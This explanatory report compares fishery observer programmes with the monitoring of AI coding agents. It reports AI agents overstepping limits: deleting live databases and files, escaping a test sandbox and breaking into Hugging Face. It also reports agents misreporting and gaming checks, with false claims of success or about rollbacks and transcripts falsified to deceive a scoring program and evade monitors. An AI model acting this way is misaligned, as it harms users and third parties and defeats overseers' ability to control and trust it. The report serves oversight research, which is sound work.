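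| What the observer reported | Cases | Still open | No infraction | Warning | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault, obstruction, intimidation or interference | 173 | 86 | 76 | 9 | 2 |
| Request not to report an event | 127 | 72 | 45 | 7 | 3 |
| Inadequate food, accommodation or medical facilities | 102 | 42 | 43 | 7 | 10 |

Governments have confirmed 38 of these 402 reports with a warning or a sanction. They found no infraction in 164, and the other 200 are still open, including eleven obstruction cases from 2015. A government may find no infraction even when the observer was right, because the only evidence is the observer's word against the captain's or because it doesn't want to penalise its own fleet.

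The number of requests for silence is probably too low, because an observer who agrees to a request has little reason to report it. None of the three questions is specifically about bribes, so the cases don't show how many requests came with an offer of money.

The eastern Pacific has far fewer recorded cases than the western Pacific. IATTC's 2021 report lists two cases of interference among the 889 trips that the review panel covered in 2019. Ecuador, the flag government, found no infraction in one and imposed a sanction in the other. IATTC reports that the panel found no cases among the 865 trips it covered in 2023. The lower count doesn't show that captains in the eastern Pacific treat observers better, because the panel there decides what counts as a possible infraction, while in the western Pacific a case can start when an observer ticks a box on a form.

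### Deaths and safety rules

WCPFC has a separate procedure for the most serious incidents, in which an observer is threatened, assaulted, injured, seriously ill, missing or presumed overboard. It has received seven such reports since 2017. The flag governments found no infraction in six, and the other, from 2020, is still open. WCPFC does not state how many of the seven involved a death.

At least 14 fishery observers around the world went missing or died in suspicious circumstances between 2015 and early 2024, according to findings by the British organisation Human Rights at Sea, reported in Saving Seafood's *Human Rights at Sea report sets recommendations* (2024). Most of the cases are unsolved, and they are not limited to purse seiners. An observer who has heard about them may be less willing to report a captain, even though they are not proof that crews killed observers.

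Both Pacific commissions now support independent communication devices that let observers call for help without using the vessel's equipment. In 2018 the member countries of the dolphin agreement voted to fund the devices, and the United States provided most of the money. IATTC reports that customs problems and then the pandemic delayed distribution of the programme's 235 devices, which came into regular use on all trips only in the second half of 2020. In the western Pacific, WCPFC's audits confirm that the observer programmes have two-way devices, but WCPFC still has to remind its members to keep them activated and maintained.

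### When observers stayed ashore

Port and border closures during the pandemic left some observers stranded at sea. In April 2020, WCPFC suspended the observer requirement for purse seiners, then repeatedly extended the suspension. In June 2022, members agreed to reinstate the requirement on 1 January 2023, according to WCPFC's *Provisional Outcomes Document* (2022).

The table combines WCPFC's count of observed trips with estimates from *Status of Observer Data Management* (2026), by Panizza, Vidal and colleagues at SPC. The two columns cover different sets of trips. WCPFC counts only trips on the high seas or in more than one country's waters, and only those whose data SPC has processed. Panizza's team estimates the total number of trips from vessel tracking.

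| Year | Observed purse-seine trips in WCPFC's data | Share of all trips with a confirmed observer |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,872 | not given |
| 2020 | 726 | not given |
| 2021 | 132 | 15% |
| 2022 | 185 | 17% |
| 2023 | 1,257 | 75% |
| 2024 | 1,348 | 89% |
| 2025 | 518 (incomplete) | 85% |

Coverage in the last three years may be higher than these percentages, because some unconfirmed trips may not have involved fishing and some observer programmes have not given SPC a list of the trips they covered. Still, three years after the rule returned, SPC can't confirm that it is being met.

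The trips that kept an observer were also unrepresentative. All 310 trips with a confirmed observer in 2021 were by vessels from Papua New Guinea, the Solomon Islands, the Philippines and the European Union. Taiwanese vessels made 281 trips that year and Kiribati's made 227, none with one confirmed. Extrapolating from the observed trips would have introduced the same placement bias as on the small seiners of the eastern Pacific.

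The raw counts for those years are misleading as well. Observers recorded 338 dead dolphins and whales on purse seiners in 2019 and 34 in 2021, an apparent fall of 90 per cent. But they watched 43,674 sets in 2019 and only 3,826 in 2021, so deaths per thousand observed sets rose slightly, from 7.7 to 8.9. A company that cut back its monitoring of AI agents could report a similar fall in harm.

Vessel tracking continued during the suspension, and WCPFC applied the stricter tracking rules for FAD closures to purse seiners throughout, as SeafoodSource reported in *Pacific fisheries observer suspensions extended* (2020). Tracking shows where a vessel went but not what its crew discarded, so on most trips managers had only the logbook as a record of discards. Observers' reports from 2025 suggest that logbooks are unreliable. On the 518 purse-seine trips entered so far, observers reported inaccurate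 records of discarded target fish 150 times.

In the eastern Pacific, observers completed 770 of 814 trips (95 per cent) by large seiners in 2020. A vessel could leave without an observer only if the observer programme certified that it could not supply one. The crew then had to report its own catch and bycatch, including dolphin deaths. IATTC provided a simple electronic form, but crews sent data for only 30 of 43 trips without an observer. Crews on Colombian vessels sent data for 6 of 13.

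That measures whether crews reported at all, not how accurate their reports were. IATTC left any self-reported dolphin deaths out of its discussion of the 2020 total because the reports were not independent. Checking whether crews reported less without an observer would require another record of the same trips, such as camera recordings. The exemption ended on 31 December 2022, and every large seiner's trip in the eastern Pacific had an observer in 2023.

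### Evidence for the safeguards

In both regions a programme, not the captain, chooses the observer, but neither Wahlen and Smith nor Lennert-Cody and Berk tested whether this reduces misreporting. Lennert-Cody and Berk included only IATTC's observers. IATTC could partly test the effect by screening both its own observers and those from national programmes, then comparing the two groups' shares of flagged sets.

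Job security probably also helps observers withstand pressure, since a new observer who depends on the next posting may find it harder to resist a captain. Several Pacific island programmes lost experienced observers during the pandemic because they could not keep employing them, and had to train replacements when full coverage returned. The dolphin agreement's members approved higher pay in October 2025, which might help, but it is too early to see any effect in the data.

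Rotation gives a captain and an observer less time to reach an understanding. It also makes statistical screening more useful, because an observer who has sailed with many captains is easier to judge separately from any one of them. According to WCPFC, many western Pacific programmes dealt with the shortage of observers after the pandemic by letting them make several trips in a row. Those trips need not be on the same vessel, but the practice gives programmes less choice in assigning observers to vessels.

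Devices that let observers contact people on shore directly may have made them safer. Obstruction cases in the western Pacific fell from 48 in 2015 to 26 in 2019 and 5 in 2023, or from 2.3 to 0.3 per hundred observed trips. These devices and better safety rules could explain the decline. But observers may also have stopped reporting obstruction because it rarely led to a penalty, and some reports from 2023 may not have reached the case system yet.

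Complaint handling has recently become worse. In 2025 SPC stopped sending observers' reports of possible violations to WCPFC's case system while the members decided on a new procedure, so the system lacks some cases from 2024 and all cases from 2025 and 2026. The missing cases include three of obstruction and seven requests to stay silent, which observers reported on the 2025 trips entered so far. This weakens observers' protection against retaliation, because a captain who threatens an observer has little to fear from a complaint that nobody investigates.

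A WCPFC working group is considering whether officials should debrief the observer and evaluate the report before opening a case. This could remove mistakes and give investigators better evidence, but it would also add another point at which someone could drop a valid complaint.

Debriefing is already routine on purse seiners. Pacific island programmes debriefed observers after about 99 per cent of purse-seine trips in 2024 and 2025, compared with about 55 per cent of longline trips, according to Panizza and colleagues. There is some evidence that talking to people works, since IATTC learned about the problem observers in the eastern Pacific from confessions and from colleagues and fishermen.

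Observer data must also be processed in time to be useful. By July 2026, SPC had received observers' records for 1,809 purse-seine trips made in 2025 and had entered 52 per cent of them. Its dedicated funding for this work, about 924,000 dollars, has not risen since the project began, and SPC can no longer afford to cover the shortfall from other sources.

Cameras could provide a second record when an observer and a captain disagree. They would help most with events on deck, such as a dead dolphin missing from the observer's form or a crew member blocking the observer's way, and much less with a threat made in a cabin. Six Pacific island countries have sent camera data from trials to SPC in recent years, but SPC received none in 2025.

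## Coding agents in customers' systems: what the developer's log contains

Coding agents write and run software for their users, often with the user's access to files and databases. No independent observer watches these sessions. When an agent destroys something, investigators have to work from whatever records the developer, the deployer and any company hosting the data happened to keep.

### A live database on Replit

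In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent from Replit, a company that lets customers build software by describing what they want and hosts the result. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted his live database during a freeze on changes to live systems. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

Replit built the agent and ran the platform it worked on, so it had more of the evidence than most developers would. Its records probably included the freeze instruction, the delete command and an earlier copy of the data. Lemkin posted about the deletion on 18 July, and California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* quotes a reply two days later from Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, which begins "We saw Jason's post." That wording suggests that, even with these records, Replit learned of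 the loss from its customer, though an internal alert could have come earlier.

When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had run commands without permission and had panicked when its queries came back empty. It called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part". It also told him, wrongly, that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin got the data back. Agents compose such explanations after the event, and a contrite tone is not evidence that they are accurate. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a statement instead of relying on it.

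According to Replit's guide, as quoted by the technology news site The Stack, the rollback returns the whole project to an earlier checkpoint and discards later changes, including the context of the conversation with the agent. A customer who repairs the damage this way may lose part of their own record of how it happened, and would then depend on Replit for a copy.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

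PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes what happened. The agent was doing a routine job in staging, a separate environment for testing, when it came across login details that did not match. It searched for an API token, a kind of password that lets software give commands to other software, and found one in an unrelated file. It then used the token to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company hosting the data. The volume held the live data, and the deletion took nine seconds.

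Several companies held part of the record. Anthropic's model wrote the command and Cursor's software ran it, so either company may have kept the text. The command consists of a web address, the token and an instruction to delete a volume whose name is a string of letters and digits. Nothing in it shows that the volume was in production, and only PocketOS knew what its customers used the data for. Railway could have looked up which service used the volume, but its software had received a valid request and carried it out. In Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the API treated the request like one from an ordinary deployment script.

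A reviewer with only the developer's log could therefore have seen that the agent deleted something without being asked, but not that car rental firms depended on what it deleted.

Crane noticed first and contacted Railway's chief executive on X within ten minutes. When he asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had broken its rules against destructive commands. This account fits the other evidence better than the Replit agent's claim about the rollback did, but Crane could tell only because he had that evidence.

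More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane was working from a three-month-old backup, and Railway could not tell him whether it could recover anything newer. Abdelwahab later reported that Railway had recovered all the data and that customers can now undo such deletions for 48 hours. Whether the deletion could be reversed depended on Railway's backups, and neither Cursor's log nor Anthropic's would contain information about them.

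### A test folder that led to live files

A case from September 2026 would be harder to spot in a log. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports a developer's claim that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent was rebuilding a testing environment as part of a repair to software that analyses stock-options data. The environment contained junctions, which point to folders elsewhere on the disk. The agent treated them as ordinary folders and followed them into the developer's live files. The damage also made the project's version history unrecoverable.

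The account comes from a Reddit post that its author has since removed, so it is weaker evidence than the other two cases, where a company confirmed the deletion. If it is accurate, the log would contain a command to clear a test environment, as the task required. The log would reveal the junctions only if the agent had happened to list them or counted the developer's files afterwards.

### How often the agent or the user notices

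*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Most came from GitHub, where programmers share code and report faults, and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a database of security flaws. In 207 of them, someone had suffered harm or demonstrated an attack. The team classified these by how the agent reacted, when the user noticed and whether the user could recover, leaving out reports that lacked these details.

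| What happened | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Agent carried on as if nothing was wrong | 68% |
| Agent acknowledged the harm | 21% |
| Agent gave a false account | 11% |
| User noticed immediately | 83% |
| User noticed later | 10% |
| User remained unaware | 8% |
| Some or all of the loss was permanent | 40% |

The 83 per cent figure is surely too high for agents in general, because people rarely report damage they haven't noticed. The cases that users didn't notice are in the sample only because security researchers found them, and they mostly involve stolen passwords and keys.

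Agents often fail to report damage because they cannot see it either. A routine command to build a program can run a hidden script that reads the user's keys and changes system settings, with no sign of this in the command or its output. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that shows the agent what each command changed and lets it undo the change. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 test tasks where it was hidden. In the other three, the changes looked consistent with the task.

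Sometimes the agent is the first to report the damage. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"; Antipov, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one, destroyed it and told the developer. Backups saved only part of the data.

Studies of ordinary sessions find much less dramatic harm. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions that programmers had made public. A language model searched them for episodes where the user corrected the agent or objected to what it had done, and found 16,118 after a second pass removed unsupported ones. In 90.5 per cent of these episodes, the only harm was wasted effort and lost trust. The agent caused easily reversed damage in 8.4 per cent, and damage that was hard to reverse in eleven episodes (0.07 per cent). The figure of eleven is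 rough, because the model's severity labels matched the human experts' in only 64 per cent of a test sample.

In 23 per cent of the episodes the agent had misreported its own work, usually by claiming success too early. In the few conversations that showed how the problem ended, the agent corrected itself unprompted in only 3 per cent of cases and after the user objected in 91 per cent. The user was acting as the observer in these sessions. If a programmer repaired the agent's mistake without mentioning it, the conversation contains no sign of it, so Tang's team could not count it.

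### People who never used the agent

On the Saturday after the PocketOS deletion, people came to collect rental cars from offices that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. The renters had probably never heard of Cursor. The agent's log does not include the disruption to them because it covers a session that ended the day before.

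Open-source maintainers, often volunteers, bear a more routine burden. They look after free software and review the changes that other people propose. An agent can write and submit a change in minutes, but a maintainer still has to read it to judge whether it is good. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Whitfill and colleagues of solutions to SWE-Bench, a set of real programming problems from open-source projects. The study found that maintainers would have rejected half of the solutions that passed the automated tests.

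That figure measures what maintainers would accept, not how much of their time agents take up. Suppose agents submit 100 changes that pass their tests, maintainers reject half, and each review takes 30 minutes. The maintainers then spend 25 hours reviewing changes they reject.

The agent's log would not show those hours. It ends with a link to the proposed change and a report that the task is complete. The review happens later, on the project's own site, between people who may have no relationship with the developer. The developer could follow the link to see whether the project accepted the change, but the link wouldn't show how long someone spent deciding or what other work that person put off.

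### What Anthropic found in its own traffic

Developers can study their logs on a scale that outsiders can't match. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers had built on the company's models. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending a message. Claude read each call with its context and rated the call's risk and the agent's independence from 1 to 10. It also judged whether the action could be undone and whether a person was involved.

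About 0.8 per cent of the calls appeared irreversible, 80 per cent came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 73 per cent appeared to have a human involved in some way. Anthropic found that Claude often mistakenly detected human involvement, so the last two figures are upper bounds.

A rate of 0.8 per cent sounds low, but it comes to about 8,000 actions in the sample, and an agent may take hundreds of actions in a session. If irreversible actions were spread evenly and independently, the chance of at least one in a session of 100 calls would be

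1 − (1 − 0.008)^100 ≈ 55%

The real share of sessions is probably lower, since irreversible actions are likely concentrated in certain kinds of agent, such as those that email customers. Anthropic cannot calculate it because it has no reliable way to link separate calls from its customers' agents into sessions. It lists this as a limitation, along with its limited view of the systems its customers have built.

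The researchers also could not tell real actions from simulated ones. The riskiest group of calls was attempts to plant code that steals keys. They believe many of these were security tests, but for privacy reasons they could not read the underlying data to check. Their software also drops any activity seen in only a few customers, so an unusual and dangerous use of agents could be missing from the results.

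Irreversibility is a poor measure of harm, and it is hard to judge from a log. An email that the user wanted to send is irreversible but harmless. Deleting a storage volume looks irreversible in a log, yet Railway restored the one that PocketOS lost. An overwritten file is lost for good if nobody has a copy, even though the overwrite looks routine.

The study has better evidence on how users supervise the agent. For Claude Code, Anthropic can follow whole sessions. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving its actions about 20 per cent of the time, and users with 750 sessions did so over 40 per cent of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. As they gain experience, users seem to move from checking each action beforehand to stepping in when something looks wrong, which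 works only for harms they can see as they happen.

### Changes compared with doing nothing

Counting side effects requires a baseline, a description of how things would have been otherwise. The natural choice is a world in which the agent did nothing. Let a(x) be the condition of some item x, such as a file or a database entry, at a chosen time after the agent has run, and let b(x) be its condition at the same time if the agent had done nothing. Then

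effects = all changes where a(x) ≠ b(x)

side effects = effects, except those that the task required or the user wanted

In the earlier example, the deletion of Tom's folder counts as a side effect because it was unwanted and the folder would still be on the shared drive if the agent had done nothing.

Comparing the drive with the do-nothing baseline avoids attributing other people's changes to the agent, such as a report that a colleague saves while the agent is working. A copy of the drive from just before the agent started would be easier to use, but the new report would then look like the agent's change. Nobody can observe the do-nothing baseline directly, so someone has to work out what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. A comparison made at the end of the session would miss any later damage.

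Researchers worked on these problems well before language models could act as agents, because they wanted to train agents to avoid side effects. In 2018 Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a penalty called relative reachability. It compares how easily the agent could reach each possible state of the world from the actual state, A, and from the baseline state, B:

penalty = (1/N) × Σ max(0, R(B, s) − R(A, s))

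The sum runs over all N possible states s, and R is a number from 0 to 1 that is higher when a state is easier to reach. In training, the agent receives its reward for the task minus a multiple of the penalty. The penalty for moving Tom's folder to another drive would be small, because the agent could move it back. The penalty for deleting the only copy would be large, because the agent could no longer reach any state in which the recordings exist.

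The choice of baseline affects how such an agent behaves. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes it didn't cause. In an example from Krakovna's team, the agent may take sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a diner from eating it. Comparing with a world where the agent never acted removes that problem but can lead the agent to undo its own work. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a belt that would otherwise carry it to destruction may put the vase back once it has the reward, because the vase breaks in the baseline world.

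Krakovna and colleagues therefore compared each action with doing nothing at that step only. After the rescue, doing nothing leaves the vase safe, so breaking it counts as a new effect. Someone monitoring a finished session may still prefer the simpler baseline, in which the agent never acted. If an agent deletes a folder and then restores it perfectly, the step-by-step method counts two changes, while the simpler baseline correctly shows no lasting harm.

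The penalty suits small simulated worlds, where a computer can list or sample the possible states. Nobody can list the possible states of a company's network or say in advance which ones matter to Tom.

### A benchmark based on permission

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) avoids the counterfactual by asking whether the user authorised each change. It introduces SABENCH, a set of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the designers list the changes that the request permits. A program then compares that list with every change the agent made:

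collateral damage = changes made − changes authorised

For example, a user asks for a reply to a customer's email about an outage, and the agent also comments on a linked internal ticket. The comment counts as collateral damage, even if it does no harm. Some requests are deliberately ambiguous, such as a request to forward an email from Alice when two of her emails fit the description. The agent should then ask what the user means, and any change it makes before asking counts against it.

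The team tested 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, once on each task. Agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2 per cent of the 2,211 runs. The rate was 38.8 per cent for ambiguous requests and 8.4 per cent for the others. Across models, it ranged from 5.5 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9 per cent for Qwen 3.5 Plus, though newer models may do better.

Excluding ambiguous requests, 4.1 per cent of the runs that met the user's goal also included a change the user had not authorised. Including those requests raises the figure to 12.8 per cent, but that is a worse estimate because the benchmark sets no goal for ambiguous requests and so counts every run on them as successful.

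A permission list is much easier to check than a do-nothing baseline, but as the paper points out, it shows whether the agent obeyed, not whether it caused harm. If Priya had told the agent to delete any folder that nobody had opened for six months, deleting Tom's recordings would have counted as authorised. The program also examines only changes the agent made through its tools in a simulated office, where every action has a known result. On a real computer, a command to clear a test folder can affect 48,000 files that it does not name.

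### What the log shows, hides and leaves out

Some harms are obvious from the log. In December 2025, Claude Code deleted most of the files on a user's Mac. After examining the log, Claude explained that the delete command had named three project folders and, by accident, the user's entire home directory (quoted in Willison, 2025). Similarly, the log of the deletion at PocketOS would show that nobody had asked for it. The developer could have discovered these harms as early as the customer did if a person or program had been checking the logs.

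Other harms are in the log, but nobody looks for them, usually because the task appears to have succeeded. Kirgis and colleagues describe agents that refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount, an error that a pass-or-fail score can hide. For many of the false claims of success that Tang and colleagues found, the log likewise contains both the claim and the evidence against it. To find these harms, a developer mostly needs to decide to look. For something as rare as a deleted database, Kirgis and colleagues advise setting the search to miss as few cases as possible, since a person can easily check the false alarms.

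The log cannot contain harms that happen after the session or outside the agent's tools. These include the maintainer's wasted hours, the renters without a booking, the mistakes that programmers silently fix, and damage by the software around the agent. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one person reports that a friend's Documents folder on a Mac was emptied on 22 September 2026, the day they first used OpenAI's coding app. The session log shows no command to delete or move the folder. The Mac's Trash changed five seconds before the first conversation began, so the poster suspects the app rather than the agent. Nobody has confirmed this, and the cause may have been something else. The poster offered OpenAI the full session log, but if the agent didn't delete the files, only records from the app or the Mac could show what did.

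## Break-ins by AI agents under test in 2026: who noticed first

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during internal tests. Both companies were measuring how well their models could hack, so they gave the agents practice targets and left off the safeguards that would normally block such work. Some of the agents went on to attack real systems outside the test.

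These cases are a poor guide to how often deployed agents break into outside systems. Customers seldom ask an agent to hack anything, and their agents run under more restrictions. When OpenAI later ran its test with the instructions and software that its customers' agents use, it found that the tendency to attack outside infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. Impossible tasks also contributed to the break-ins. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a weakness in a piece of software. No model has solved 198 of them in OpenAI's tests, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

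Records were divided in these tests as they would be with a customer's agent. The developer held the agents' transcripts, and each organisation that the agents attacked held the logs of its own systems. But a developer can search its own tests more easily than its customers' sessions, because it has each complete run and no customer's privacy to protect. On the other hand, neither company ran these tests with the monitors it had for its released products. The delays in detection therefore can't be applied directly to deployed agents.

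### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on tasks from a test called ExploitGym. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without open access to the internet. Many found a way to exchange messages, and some reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets, to look for material that would help them pass the test. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

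The table gives the main dates, mostly from OpenAI's report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents in training exchange messages and reach the internet without permission | A team at OpenAI |
| 27 June | Agents probe OpenAI's research network | OpenAI's security staff, who let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | Agents overload an internal software service that they have taken over | OpenAI's security staff, who shut the service down |
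| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which contains the intrusion on 13 July | Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | The public |
| 19 July | Agents break further into OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI's security staff |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence and find the link | Both companies |

OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, so Hugging Face had stopped the attack a week before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

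### What Hugging Face could reconstruct

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and several signals together revealed the compromise, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company did not stop the agents before they did serious damage. The agents took less than 13 hours to go from running commands on one server process to administrator-level control in several clusters of machines. The last action Hugging Face reconstructed came about 58 hours after the agents first extracted data from its servers. Most of the attack fell on a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day, which suggests that serious alerts did not reach anyone that quickly in July.

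Hugging Face knew that AI agents were behind the intrusion but not whose they were. It reported the intrusion to the police and said it could not identify the model. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still attributed the attack only to an "AI agent framework". An affected party may know exactly what happened to its systems but not whom to contact about it.

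A week after the link emerged, Hugging Face published a detailed timeline. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the timeline's summary, which covers about 17,600 actions in some 6,280 groups between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face built the timeline from its own logs and from logs the agents had left on an outside machine they were using as a base. It recovered the agents' logs while fighting the intrusion.

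Hugging Face learned about the early part of the attack because the agents had left a log where the company could find it. The daily figures in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* show that 4,914 of the actions, 28 per cent of the total, took place on 9 and 10 July, before the agents got into Hugging Face's servers. The company's own systems would have recorded few of these. Other victims can't rely on agents leaving a log they can find.

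Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contributed to the timeline, so it is not completely independent of OpenAI. But Hugging Face had already reported more than 17,000 recorded events in its disclosure of 16 July, before the two companies had made the connection, so it had most of its count without OpenAI's help.

Hugging Face was less successful at working out the agents' motive. It believed they wanted to steal the solutions to the test, but investigators who later read the agents' written reasoning concluded that most were trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scoring program. The difference hardly matters to the victim, but a developer who wants to prevent the next attack needs to know the motive, which requires someone to read the transcripts.

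Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the requests. Hugging Face then switched to an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. An outside monitor who relies on a developer's model to investigate that developer's agents could have the same problem.

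### The warnings that OpenAI already had

OpenAI had noticed parts of the problem before 19 July. In May one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff responding to a security alert traced the activity to ExploitGym and found the improvised message board, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July other responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of an internal service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weakness. Tests of hacking ability resumed on 7 July, and the agents were on the internet again the next day.

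According to OpenAI, the managers responsible for incident response did not know about the message board in early July, or did not grasp its significance. So different people had seen different parts of the problem, and each part looked like a technical fault they could repair. This failure differs from one in which nobody reads the logs. An outside observer who reported only to the staff on call on 27 June might have changed nothing.

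On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a security tool raised an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own research systems, not about Hugging Face. The next day OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already done so because the intruder had used them, which Willison (2026) gives as his favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

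OpenAI found the credentials through its own investigation, so it would probably have discovered the break-in within days even if Hugging Face had noticed nothing. But that investigation started because the agents had also attacked OpenAI. If they had harmed only Hugging Face, none of the alerts OpenAI describes would have led it to the break-in.

OpenAI uses AI models to read its agents' written reasoning and actions and flag signs of misbehaviour, but this monitoring was not running on these tests. OpenAI had concentrated it on staff who used agents for coding, not on research work such as ExploitGym. OpenAI reports that its current system would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Observers who sail only on Ecuadorian vessels leave the same kind of gap, because they miss harm caused by the rest of the fleet.

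The claim is plausible, because many of the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI was describing a system it had expanded after the incident, when it knew what to look for. Paging people also does not by itself stop the agents, as the events of 27 June showed. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. That rule may matter more than the monitor, since on 27 June it would have required somebody to justify letting the test continue.

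OpenAI has since searched the records of millions of training and test runs. It found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had both become more common during the training that produced the research model. In some cases the training process had rewarded the agent for them. The evidence was in OpenAI's records before July, but nobody had searched for it.

### Six days inside OpenAI

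At OpenAI's invitation, three outsiders examined what the agents had done. Two were from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out their findings.

They worked from a copy of the agents' main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and from about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning. Roughly 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of 533 agents already active on the board before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined in. In their reasoning, agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their task and justified it as useful to the others.

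OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. This method would tend to miss agents that had used the board but stayed out of the attack. After the investigators pointed this out in a draft, OpenAI invited them back and provided a further 1,196 transcripts, which overlapped with the first set. It had selected these with a simple search for agents that had used the board, whatever they did there.

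To check whether the larger set was complete, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity. Because many transcripts had gaps, they estimated that they could see a little over 90 per cent of that activity.

However, both records came from OpenAI, so the check would not have revealed anything missing from both the board and the transcripts. Hugging Face's list of 17,600 actions would make a better comparison, because part of it comes from logs that OpenAI never held. Matching two separate lists can also give an estimate of what is missing from both. The investigators mention one such comparison, in which the transcripts and Hugging Face's account agree that the agents lost access on 13 July.

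### Falsified transcripts

Agents had falsified part of the record in about 7 per cent of the transcripts that the investigators examined, even though software writes the transcripts, which should make them more reliable than a captain's logbook. The agents had found a way to make the transcript show one command while a different one ran. In one case the transcript showed a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST".

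All the falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious experiments of this kind. The agents were preparing to deceive the scoring program, which they thought would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, but OpenAI had not set up that check. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents never gave deceiving a human as the motive in their reasoning. At least a fifth of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts.

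The figure of 7 per cent comes from an AI model that searched the transcripts and found 96 cases. It missed some that the investigators knew about, so the true share is probably higher. The investigators could not rule out subtler falsification, but they argue that an agent able to hide its tracks completely would probably have left some half-successful attempts, and they found none. That seems reasonable for agents that discussed their plans so openly, but the argument would be much weaker for agents that did not write down their intentions.

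The investigators found falsified results in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement in its report that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate the record of agents' actions affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The statement comes in a passage about cheating during training, so it may not refer to the July tests, but OpenAI does not explain the difference.

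Even crude falsification can mislead someone monitoring an agent. If the agent that deleted Tom's recordings had been able to alter its transcript in this way, the transcript would show a harmless command, and a monitor who read every line would find nothing wrong. The shared drive's own records would still show the deletion, unless the agent had also gained control of the drive. In October 2026 METR argued that companies should protect their logging tools as critical security infrastructure, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

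### How far the investigation can be trusted

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, on topics such as the agents' instructions, their reasoning and how they worked together. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, which left out the activity in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. Nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The investigators did not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced it, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate. They could not run the research model themselves.

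OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed thirty quotations from the agents' reasoning, whereas the private version had more than a hundred. The investigators state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Readers cannot check this, though the investigators would risk their reputation if it were untrue.

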